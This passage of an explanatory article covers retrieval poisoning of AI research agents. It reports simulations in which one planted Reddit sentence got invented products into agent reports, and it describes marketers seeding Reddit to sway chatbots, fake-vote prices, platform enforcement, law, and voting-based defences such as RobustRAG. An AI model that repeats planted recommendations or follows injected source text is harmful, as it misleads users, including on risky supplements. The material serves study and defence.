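| Roomba or Dyson | 14.3% | 18.2% | no exposed runs |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to recommend an unfamiliar name when it fits naturally into the answer. An unknown breakdown service fits easily into a list of alternatives to AAA, the American motoring club. An unknown cryptocurrency looks more suspicious in an answer to someone who wants investment advice. The same reasoning could explain the vacuum cleaner results, since a user who asks which of two vacuum cleaners is better isn't looking for a third.

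But scepticism while writing the report can't fully explain the cryptocurrency result. STORM cited the edited page in only 28.6% of its exposed runs on that topic, compared with all of those on roadside assistance. Its agents may have found other pages about cryptocurrency more useful, which would have made the planted recommendation less likely to be considered.

The samples for individual topics are also small. On the topic of cancelling Comcast, Co-STORM mentioned the invented service in 41.2% of exposed runs in one test and 72.2% in another, with planted sentences of about the same length. The wording of the sentences may have differed slightly, and with fewer than 20 exposed runs in each test, chance alone could account for much of the gap.

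That separate test measured the effect of length. When the text was eight words long, Co-STORM usually cited the page but mentioned the service only 15.4% of the time. At about 21 words, roughly the length of an ordinary snippet, it mentioned the service every time. STORM's rate rose similarly, from 42.9% to 88.9%. Eight words were apparently too few for the model to turn into a recommendation. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, probably because longer text doesn't help if the system doesn't select it.

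OmniThink was the most resistant system because it keeps only the three retrieved snippets most similar to each planned section of the report. Software measures this similarity by representing each snippet and section as a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A snippet containing the planted sentence must therefore rank above snippets from other pages to be kept. Co-STORM adds every retrieved snippet to its notes, which explains why it cited the edited page in every exposed run.

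When OmniThink cited the page, the language model doesn't seem to have been any better at leaving the product out. Assuming that every report that mentioned the product also cited the page, 63% of the OmniThink reports that cited it named the product, compared with 67% for STORM and 51% for Co-STORM. OmniThink's advantage came mainly from citing the page less often, and its filter measures relevance rather than truth.

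### Complete threads

The snippets were short partly because Reddit blocks the simple method these systems use to open pages. A commercial agent with better access might read the whole thread, where one added comment would be a smaller share of the text. To test this, the team fetched complete threads from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them per topic. The threads had a median length of about 1,000 words.

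| System | Mentioned, if exposed: snippets | Mentioned, if exposed: full threads |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% |

Both columns show results for edits to up to three pages. The extra text reduced the mention rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the planted passage was ten times as long as before. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the full threads with their one-page snippet test. The reduction looks smaller in that comparison, and Co-STORM appears to have none.

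Still, the planted passage appeared in a substantial share of reports, even though it made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the text that the searches returned and was at the end of the thread, where it was most likely to be cut off. The overall mention rates, which include runs without exposure, were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%. Once the systems had accepted a page, none of them checked whether one part of it was less reliable than the rest. This test doesn't depend on what a search engine puts in a snippet, so it is better evidence about agents that read whole pages.

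The abstract misdescribes this experiment too. It gives 30% to 53% as the citation rate when an entire subreddit is poisoned, but those figures are the mention rates in the last column.

### Questions about supplements

The revised paper adds a test, run after early publicity about the study, that uses questions from real people. After that publicity, a supplements forum on Reddit recognised that it was being targeted and changed its moderation. The team collected posts from related forums by people deciding whether to take a substance. Most posts were about experimental peptides or about drugs that some people take in the hope of living longer, and there is little good evidence for either. A language model rewrote each post as a single question, keeping details such as doses and other medicines. This produced 460 questions.

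Editing one page caused the agents to recommend an invented compound about 10% of the time, well below the rates in the main test. One likely reason is that these questions came from people with different circumstances, so a single page was less likely to come up for all of them. The 10% rate is therefore a more useful guide to what one edit might achieve across a broad subject, although it still comes from a simulation. It is also a worrying rate for medical advice, which can do more harm than a bad restaurant recommendation.

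### Blocking forums and looking for planted text

Zhang and colleagues examined defences applied before the agent receives its sources, while it reads them, and after it has written the report.

The simplest defence is to exclude user-generated content altogether. The team removed results from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, before they reached Co-STORM. This stops any attack that depends on those platforms, but not one that uses a smaller forum or a hacked blog.

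According to the abstract, blocking user-generated content makes reports worse, but the measured difference was tiny. A language model that grades text scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it had about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports were slightly shorter. A system that searched again might lose even less quality and variety.

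The better argument for keeping UGC is that these scores don't measure the first-hand knowledge people go to forums for. Somebody who has owned a vacuum cleaner for two years may know that its battery fails, and a restaurant's regular customers may know that the chef has left. A well-written report without such details could still score highly for depth and relevance. The scores also don't show whether the advice was correct. So removing UGC probably makes some answers worse, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much. The loss would presumably be larger for local restaurants than for weight-loss supplements, where the agents found hardly any UGC.

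A less drastic option is to have a language model check each source for signs of manipulation. The team considered this too expensive and noted that the checker might also reject honest posts that mention a brand. By the team's own calculation, however, checking only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% more model calls, while checking every source would add 33% to 61%.

The researchers also tested statistical filters that need less computation, using 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. These filters usually flag text with high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts it poorly, because some older poisoning methods produce garbled text. The planted advertisements were slightly more predictable than ordinary Reddit posts, so a normal filter would have removed honest comments first. Flagging the most predictable text instead wouldn't have helped much. The best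 method ranked a planted snippet as more fluent than an ordinary one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and such a filter would penalise people for writing clearly.

Finally, the team compared reports containing the invented product with clean reports on the same question. These pairs were very similar, more so than pairs of clean reports on different questions within a topic, and the team concluded that filtering the output doesn't work. That comparison is too easy to pass, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions, whether or not somebody has tampered with them. A fairer test would use pairs of clean reports on the same question as the baseline. In any case, one added sentence changes so little of a long report that overall similarity is a poor way to detect it.

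None of these filters checks whether anyone else recommends the product. The two-source rule that would have rejected the glue advice would probably have rejected many of the planted recommendations too, because an invented restaurant has no support outside the edited page. For a similar reason, some proposed defences have the model answer from each passage separately and then take a vote among the answers.

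### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini was already an old, small model when the study appeared, so a stronger one might be harder to fool. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents built on these models searched a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. The researchers asked them 120 shopping questions and counted an agent as fooled if it saw a fake brand and its final answer presented that brand positively, even with a phrase as weak as "worth considering".

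The pages presented the same false claims with increasing sophistication. The simplest just stated the claim, typically in a personal or forum post, while the most sophisticated added apparent evidence, such as ratings, certificates and customer feedback. Each agent also had a second set of instructions that warned it about manipulated sources. The table shows how often exposed agents were fooled.

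| Model | Simple claim | Claim with fake evidence | Simple claim, after warning | Fake evidence, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

Bi and colleagues planted whole pages, whereas the Cornell study added a sentence to an existing page, so these results don't replicate that study. The percentages also appear to come from only about 60 exposed questions each, so small differences mean little. But the results show that replacing GPT-4o-mini with a much stronger model wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. Without a warning, simple claims fooled two of the most capable models tested about 30% of the time.

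Even with the warning, agents rarely checked the brand independently. Bi and colleagues counted runs in which an agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that wasn't planted. This happened in about 2% of exposed runs without the warning and 17% with it. Agents that did check sometimes recommended the fake brand anyway. More reasoning before answering made such recommendations less common in both models the team tried. For Kimi-K3, it reduced the rate from 47.8% to 38.1% without the warning and from 30.1% to 21.3% with it.

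Warned agents also used about 25% more tokens on average, and all ten scored slightly lower for usefulness when a model graded their answers. The largest drop was 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

By contrast, Luo and colleagues report that ordinary promotional text had almost no effect in their simulations. However, they focused on whether a product became the report's top recommendation, which is much harder to achieve than a mention. Sol Azteca would not have counted as a success by that measure, because the Austin report placed it after several real restaurants.

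### What remains untested

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of attack on a commercial deep-research product from start to finish. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of the security of AI search and research agents and found none that had done so. Only three considered an attacker who edits existing pages, and most of the others assumed that the attacker publishes new ones. Zhang and colleagues decided not to try because they would have had to put false recommendations on the live web, where real people might have followed them.

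Bi and colleagues describe how, in March 2026, television investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews and customer testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations. Like the hot-dog hoax, this fooled commercial systems, but it took many fake pages, and the chatbots weren't writing deep-research reports.

The Cornell topics also came from a larger collection the team had built around questions likely to attract both forum answers and scammers, rather than from a random sample of what people ask. Factual questions with authoritative sources would probably give lower rates. Triedman's co-author Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. That may be true of the three systems his team attacked, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's citations,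 which were almost entirely to established media, government sites and official product pages.

The study also didn't measure how long a planted comment would stay up. Reddit told 404 Media that it has 20 years' experience of removing manipulated content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human. It added that attempts to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice. A single sentence recommending a restaurant is harder to notice than a long advertisement because it looks like thousands of honest comments, and Zhang doubts that moderators could distinguish it from those by the text alone. They would need other clues, such as the account's history or the same recommendation appearing in many threads.

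## Companies that seed Reddit to reach AI answers

The Cornell team only simulated its planted sentences, but Reddit moderators say companies are planting real ones. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a busy forum about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped members from starting new threads about peptides or hormone replacement therapy (HRT). They said sellers were using the forum for answer engine optimisation (AEO), meaning writing or placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Marketers also call this generative engine optimisation (GEO).

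Peptides are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Insulin and the GLP-1 drugs used for weight loss are approved and well-studied examples. Some of the other peptides that people discuss on r/biohackers have been tested only in animals, so a chatbot may find little about them apart from forum posts and sellers' pages.

### What the moderators reported

404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* brought the story to a wider public on 3 June. The moderators described two kinds of promotion, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). In the simpler kind, a company account or a paid poster joins a thread and recommends a product. One moderator was fairly relaxed about this, because "that type of marketing has always existed".

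The other kind worried the moderators more. Someone starts a thread with a vague, provocative question, such as whether the hype about vitamin D is justified. Almost everyone on the forum has an opinion, so the thread fills with sincere replies. Other accounts then mention a brand where it seems to fit the discussion. The moderator said agencies plan all of this after working out which kinds of thread AI systems favour.

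The accounts are hard to recognise because their owners "warm them up" first, posting on unrelated subjects until the history looks like an ordinary member's to a moderator who checks it. Some campaigns pay real people to post, and a test for bots will miss them. Others run communities that reward members for promoting a brand.

The moderators still let members discuss the two subjects in weekly megathreads, which are single long threads for a whole topic. This gives the moderators fewer places to watch. It may also make the posts less likely to come up when someone searches for one compound, since a title like "weekly peptide discussion" matches that search less closely than a title naming the compound. But the rule doesn't affect older threads, and it doesn't stop the vitamin D tactic, in which the opening question needn't mention peptides.

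The moderators also feared punishing innocent people. One said that spotting the posts had become "pattern recognition" and called the risk of over-moderation "very real". Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 comments are planted, and that moderators remove 80% of those and 5% of the sincere ones. They would remove 16 planted comments and 49 sincere ones, so about three quarters of the removed comments would be sincere. The megathread rule avoids accusing anyone, but it restricts everybody who wants to start a thread about HRT.

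The moderators accepted that drawback because the products could hurt people. The forum attracts teenagers who want to grow taller or build muscle, and the moderators believed sellers were trying to get these teenagers to buy peptides.

### Evidence about posts and evidence about answers

The moderators' account is good evidence that companies are promoting products on the forum, and some agencies openly sell this service. One agency, RedRover, offers "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts" on its website, according to PPC Land. But the moderators didn't publish a count of the suspicious posts or show which companies had paid for them. They also had no record of chatbots' answers before and after the posts appeared, so their account doesn't show that any answers changed.

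Some summaries go beyond this evidence. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaign "distorts AI-generated answers". The entry gives no example of a distorted answer and is labeled as AI-written.

The most direct claim of success comes from Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM creates Reddit posts for brands. She told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts, in some cases within a day, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Retrieval can work that quickly, but a citation doesn't show that ChatGPT recommended the client, and Ahmed has a reason to emphasise her successes. She also said that Reddit had since removed some of those posts.

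Google's John Mueller warned in August 2025 that the harder people push new acronyms like AEO and GEO, "the more likely they're just making spam and scamming". Google has an interest in discouraging the practice, but his warning is a reason to be careful with agencies' success stories.

There is better evidence that the method could work. In the Cornell simulation, one edited page got an invented compound into about 10% of answers to real people's questions about supplements. PPC Land also describes a 2025 experiment in which text placed on expired web domains with very little standing in search rankings changed answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity. Neither involved live posts on r/biohackers. To test those directly, researchers could ask several chatbots the same questions about peptides every day and record which brands they named. If a brand disappeared from the answers soon after Reddit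 removed posts about it, while similar brands stayed, the posts were probably why the chatbots had named it.

### How often AI products cite Reddit

Companies target Reddit because they believe chatbots rely on it, and both Google and OpenAI pay to use its posts. Ordinary search has also become less dependable for marketers. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, said in April 2026 that its customers' traffic from unpaid search results had fallen by 27% in a year. It launched a tool for answer engine optimization (AEO) the same month, so it benefits when marketers worry about losing search traffic.

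Published figures on how often AI products cite Reddit look contradictory, mainly because they measure different things. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers with ten links each, and 15 of the answers link to Reddit once. Reddit then has 1.5% of the links but appears in 15% of the answers. If the other 985 links are spread thinly across hundreds of websites, Reddit is also the most cited site. A marketing firm could truthfully report any of these results, though each would give a very different impression of Reddit's importance.

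Many of the best-known counts come from companies that sell marketing services. Profound, which helps brands appear in AI answers, put Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations at 1.8% in June 2025 and 1.2% that autumn, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). That is a fall of a third, though Axios calls the second figure "only slightly less". The table compares Profound's count with two by academic researchers and with an older figure for Google's search results.

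| What was counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT citations that went to Reddit (Profound, reported by Axios) | Autumn 2025 | 1.2% |
| Links in Google's AI Overviews that went to Reddit (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 0.87% |
| OpenAI Deep Research citations that went to Reddit (the Cornell team) | 2026 | 0 of 748 |
| Google searches for product reviews in which Reddit appeared (reported by PPC Land) | December 2024 | 97.5% |

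The first two figures are close, which makes Profound's count more believable despite the company's commercial interest. None of the 748 citations from OpenAI's research agent were to Reddit, though a rate of 1.2% would have produced about nine. The agent may use stricter rules about sources than ordinary ChatGPT, or the questions may have been different. The last row describes pages of search results, so it doesn't show how often an AI system used Reddit.

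An overall average is also of limited use to a company that sells one product. About half of Xu and colleagues' sample concerned sport, while a peptide seller cares about a few questions on particular compounds. Reddit could supply only 1% of all citations but most of the citations on those questions. Sources also differ between chatbots. Muck Rack, a public relations software company, found that Claude relied more on academic, government and technical sources, and ChatGPT more on news organisations, according to Axios. None of these counts includes Reddit threads that a model reads but doesn't link to.

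### The price of votes and accounts

Fake support on Reddit is cheap to buy. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists the following advertised prices, collected on 2 November.

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| One downvote | $0.01 |
| A comment from an older account | $0.20 |
| A post from an account at least two months old with over 500 karma | $15 |
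| A new account | $0.093 |
| An account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |

At these prices, a post from an established account with five supporting comments and 20 upvotes would cost $16.40. The seller delivers about 50 votes an hour by default so the increase looks natural. It advertises downvotes as a way to push down a competing post. Buyers don't necessarily get what they pay for, because Reddit may cancel the votes or suspend the accounts.

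Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents' worth of upvotes, or 20 votes at two cents each, would bring a post into the range of scores that chatbots quote. This suggests that chatbots cite plenty of posts with modest scores, as Google did with the glue comment, which had eight upvotes. It doesn't show that buying 20 votes would cause a chatbot to cite a post, since chatbots may cite posts with such scores because they are common.

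Readers' reactions don't reliably expose fake members either. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that machine-generated text on Reddit drew about as much engagement as text by people, and in a few cases more. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, though some of the machine-generated text may have been honest and useful.

### What Reddit's enforcement figures count

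Reddit announced on 6 July 2026 that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, according to The Star. It also revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. At two cents each, that many votes would cost only about $40,000, so cancelling them may not discourage buyers much. The company also says it prevents up to 23 million "spam views" a day. According to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*, these are views that the spam would have received if Reddit hadn't blocked it, so the figure depends on Reddit's own estimate.

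News reports disagree about what these numbers mean for users. Reddit says people saw 20% less spam in the first quarter. The Star and Kumari, in *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*, compare this with a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares it with the previous three months. The year-earlier comparison is probably correct, because Kumari quotes "year-on-year" from Reddit's statement. Social Media Today treats the 23 million views as a sign that inauthentic activity has increased significantly, but Reddit attributes the growth in the spam it catches mainly to better detection.

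The number of posts caught can't settle this, because it depends on both the amount of spam and the share that the systems detect. If 25,000 posts a day are 90% of the total, Reddit misses about 2,800. If they are half, it misses 25,000, and if they are a fifth, it misses 100,000. The reported fall in exposure also leaves out planted recommendations that nobody ever recognises, because Reddit can only count views of posts it has identified as spam at some point.

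Reddit could estimate how many planted posts it misses by having software and human reviewers each check the same sample. If the software flags 100 planted posts, the reviewers flag 80, and 40 are on both lists, then the software found half of what the reviewers found. If the two methods are independent, the software probably found half of all the planted posts, so the total is about 200. But both methods are likely to miss a well-disguised post, which would make their errors correlated and the true total higher than 200.

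One investigation provides a rare estimate of the share of covert accounts that Reddit's routine moderation catches. In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. Novaknown reports that 282 of them had earned some karma from other users' votes, and that routine moderation had removed 145 of those (51%) before the investigation began. The real rate was lower if the investigation missed some accounts. Reddit's systems have changed a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence of how well they work now.

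Reddit also depends heavily on the volunteers who moderate individual forums. They made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments between July and December 2025. That figure covers every kind of rule-breaking, not just hidden advertising, and moderators have automated tools, so a person didn't necessarily read each post. Still, moderators know their subject and their regular members, which helps them recognise a suspicious recommendation that software would accept.

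Some marketers avoid volunteer moderators by creating subreddits and moderating them. Ahmed told Bloomberg that new subreddits had helped some of her clients in niche industries get cited by AI systems. A company that runs its own subreddit controls which posts stay up, and in a niche there may be few other pages to compete with it. Ahmed acknowledged that stricter enforcement had increased the risk of suspension, and said her agency would keep publishing so that new posts could replace deleted ones.

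Moderators had already been struggling with machine-written posts for years. *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023), a study of how they dealt with AI-generated content, warned that AI could make coordinated campaigns cheaper, more effective and better targeted.

### Checking that an account is human

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for permitted bots and checks on suspicious accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes the announcement, titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". An account must show that a person runs it only if Reddit detects signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting. Huffman said this would be "rare" and wouldn't affect most users, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail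 the check.

Reddit users can prove they are human with a passkey (a login credential stored on a device) or a face scan on their phone. In *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*, Jacobs also lists World ID, an identity service co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, though Engadget describes it as an option Reddit was still considering. Some countries and US states require government identification, which Reddit says it doesn't prefer. Jacobs says Reddit removes around 100,000 bot or spam accounts a day. That is four times the number of spam posts and comments it catches, which fits Reddit's statement that it tries to stop suspicious accounts before they post.

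These checks should make large bot networks more expensive to run. They do much less against the tactics on r/biohackers, because someone paid to post can pass them all with an ordinary phone. Novaknown points out that Reddit's rules also allow people to write posts with AI, so someone could pass the checks and then paste in advertisements written by a chatbot.

An unauthorised experiment shows how hard it can be for readers to notice AI-written comments. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI personas on r/changemyview, a debate forum, for about four months in 2024 and 2025. The personas posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which members award to replies that change their minds. The people they argued with reportedly didn't realise they were talking to AI, and the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. The comments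 were written to persuade people in debates, so the experiment doesn't show how often members would miss an advertisement. The personas' human operators could presumably have passed Reddit's new checks.

### Google's rules and their measured effects

Google can act against manipulation later, when it decides which pages to show or summarise. Its spam policy, extended in May 2026, applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) uses the Cornell study to argue that such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. Google can lower the ranking of a website that is mostly spam or remove it from the results, but lowering the ranking of a thread with 60 honest comments and one planted one also hides the honest comments. The policy doesn't apply to other companies' chatbots.

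Google also updated its automated spam detection four times between January and early October. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes these updates and a study by the search consultant Lily Ray. Ray studied pages on which companies rank their own product first in a list of the "best" ones, and found that citations of these pages in AI Overviews had fallen by 38%. She also examined Google's AI answers to 100 queries about business software. When an answer cited one of these lists, it left the company that wrote the list out of its recommendations 83% of the time.

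The 83% figure is a good reason not to treat citations as success, because a company's own list may help Google recommend its competitors. But the company did get its recommendation in the other 17% of cases, and the figure doesn't show how often Google would have recommended the same companies without the lists. The 38% fall is encouraging, but the new policy may not have caused it, since Google also changes its ranking systems and models, and companies may have taken down some of the lists. Ray advises businesses that Google has penalised, so she benefits when they take its enforcement seriously.

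Neither result can be applied to Reddit with much confidence. When a company publishes a list on its own website and ranks itself first, software can compare the top name with the site's name. That check doesn't work on a planted Reddit comment, because the site's name doesn't show who paid for it. If self-promoting lists stop working, some companies may well put more effort into forums.

In October Google also updated its advice for websites that publish other people's content. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the changes. The advice now explicitly covers tools that let people publish shared pages, AI-generated content or web apps. Google tells the owners of these tools to keep pages meant only for people who have the link out of search results by default. It also suggests alerts for sudden increases in new pages, or for "a small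 number of users generating a large share of indexable URLs".

That last suggestion would help a website find one spammer who publishes thousands of pages, but not 50 paid people who each leave a single comment in a busy thread. The document is advice for website owners, and most of the new text concerns pages that were never meant for search engines, so little of it applies directly to r/biohackers.

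### Laws on hidden promotion

Many of the posts the moderators described may already be illegal. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 bans fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including ones attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on companies that knew they were breaking the rule.

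How the rule applies to Reddit depends on the post. The rule defines consumer reviews as evaluations on sites that are at least partly dedicated to collecting them, so it may not cover reviews on a discussion forum. A testimonial is any promotional message that readers are likely to take for a customer's own opinion, so an invented success story about a peptide fits that definition better. Paying a real customer for an honest opinion is different, but the FTC's general position is that the payment must be disclosed. The vague question about vitamin D contains no recommendation, so on its own it probably breaks neither rule.

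The FTC rule also bans buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or likes from bots, for commercial purposes. Purchased upvotes look similar, although a seller could argue that they measure a post's popularity rather than the influence of a person or company.

The FTC acted against both kinds of deception before the rule existed. In 2019 it settled with Devumi, which had sold fake followers, views and likes, and with Sunday Riley, a skincare brand whose staff had posed as customers in reviews on Sephora's website. Since April 2025, Britain has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal a payment, and its competition regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

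No regulator appears to have brought a case over Reddit posts written to influence chatbots. An investigator would have to connect an anonymous account to the company that paid for the posts, and Reddit's human checks don't do that. Huffman said they are meant to confirm that a person is behind the account, "not who that person is". Payment records from an agency would be much better evidence, and agencies that advertise this work openly are easier to find than the people who post for them.

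## Proposals for combining many sources more safely

Reddit and its moderators try to remove planted posts before a chatbot can read them, but they will always miss some. Several research groups have therefore worked on ways to combine sources so that a few bad ones can't determine the answer. One approach is to have the model answer from each source separately and then combine the answers by vote. Others give more weight to sources with a good record, or accept a claim only when people who usually disagree both support it.

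### A vote across separate passages

Most systems put all the retrieved passages into a single input, where one planted passage can affect how the model reads the others. It may even contain an instruction to ignore them, an attack known as prompt injection. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a defence for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents.

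In its basic form, RobustRAG gives the model one passage at a time. If the question is which mountain is highest, the model writes a short answer from each of ten passages, or "I don't know" when a passage doesn't help. A single passage that falsely names Mount Fuji can then affect only one of the ten answers.

The system then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. Written answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. Xiang and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords alone. Repeating "Fuji" fifty times in one passage doesn't help an attacker, because each answer can add only one to a keyword's count.

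The other solution combines the answers while the model is writing. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately from each passage. The system adds up the probabilities, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

### How many replaced passages a majority survives

Suppose eight passages give usable answers, six for A and two for B. If someone replaces a passage supporting A with one supporting B, A's lead shrinks from four votes to two, and A still wins 5 to 3. A second such replacement produces a 4–4 tie.

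More generally, if A has a votes and B has b, then after k replacements A has at least a − k and B has at most b + k, so A's lead is at least a − b − 2k. The majority answer, true or false, is therefore certain to survive if its original lead is greater than 2k, whatever the planted passages contain. A majority of 6 to 2 is certain to survive one replacement but not two.

The calculation changes slightly when an attacker publishes new pages instead of editing existing ones. New pages push the lowest-ranked passages out of the results, so Xiang and colleagues count only the votes of the passages that remain. Each planted page can add at most one vote to the runner-up. The leading answer must therefore be ahead by more than k votes among the remaining passages, where k is the number of planted pages.

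RobustRAG was tested on samples of 100 questions, with ten passages from Google per question and protection against one planted passage. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, voting got 81% of the multiple-choice questions right when no passage was planted, and the guarantee covered 71%. On short-answer questions, the keyword method got 71% right, but the guarantee covered only 38%. An ordinary system got 69% of these right and had no guarantee.

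The guarantee describes the worst possible attack, and real attacks did much less damage. When Xiang and colleagues planted an instruction in one passage, the keyword method answered 72% of the short-answer questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%. Without the defence, the model answered 5% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 66%. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Reading ten passages separately takes less than ten times as long because each reading covers only one passage.

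The keyword threshold gives no protection when a system has five usable answers or fewer, which can easily happen in a data void. In the tests with short answers, a keyword had to appear in a fifth of the usable answers or in three of them, whichever was fewer. With ten usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a product that only one page recommends is filtered out. With five or fewer, one appearance is enough, so every keyword passes.

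Reading passages separately also works badly for questions that need facts from several of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but didn't test this.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

A list of keywords loses a lot of information when the answer should be a paragraph. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, but uses a second, smaller model to judge whether each pair of answers is contradictory. The system then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict. If documents 1, 2 and 3 form one such group and 1, 2 and 5 form another, it keeps 1, 2 and 3, because the search engine ranked document 3 above document 5. The main model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

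The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attack tests, one of the ten contained a planted instruction. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. GPT-4o graded the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, top document attacked | Questions, tenth document attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, tenth document attacked |
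|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and its advantage over RobustRAG was greatest for biographies. For larger searches, Shen and colleagues had the model answer from 20 small samples of the documents, chosen so that higher-ranked documents appeared more often. This version still performed reasonably well when 20 of the 50 documents were corrupted, although the corrupted ones were all at the bottom of the ranking.

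Shen and colleagues' method has a weaker mathematical guarantee than RobustRAG. If attackers control no more than a fifth of the documents, the chance that the chosen group contains none of theirs approaches certainty as the number of documents grows. But this depends on how well the smaller model detects contradictions. With ten documents, eight of them honest, its rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 6%, and the limit becomes stricter as honest documents are added. The model that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores measure something slightly different and don't show that the model meets the condition. Ten documents may also be too few for the guarantee to apply.

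Recommendations are a more serious problem. Shen and colleagues expect a planted product to produce an answer that contradicts the honest ones, which is reasonable when a question has one right answer, such as which car sells best. But a recommendation for an invented restaurant such as Sol Azteca needn't contradict the honest ones, so the planted page could stay in the group. If the smaller model did treat different recommendations as contradictions, it would also separate honest diners with different favourites, and the largest group might be a single page.

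Preferring high-ranked documents can also help an attacker. Getting a new website to the top of Google's results is difficult, but anyone with an account may be able to comment on a Reddit thread that already ranks there.

### Weighting sources by their record

A simple vote counts an encyclopedia and an anonymous blog equally. If a developer knew how often each source was right, they could give the more accurate sources more weight. Checking thousands of sources by hand would be too expensive, so Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, tried to infer reliability from how often sources agree.

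The RA-RAG system first has the model answer many factual questions, using one source at a time. All sources start with equal weight, so the most common answer to each question wins. The system then scores each source by the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring questions the source doesn't cover. It repeats the vote with more weight on the higher-scoring sources, rescores them, and continues until the weights settle.

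With N sources, a source whose estimated reliability is w gets a weight of Nw − 1. If a question also has N possible answers, a source that guesses at random is right 1/N of the time, so it gets a weight of zero.

In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, the question is when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* returns. Three of the six sources give an answer. Two give November 2018, and one gives the correct date, November 2017. The two wrong sources have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The correct source has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so it outweighs the other two combined.

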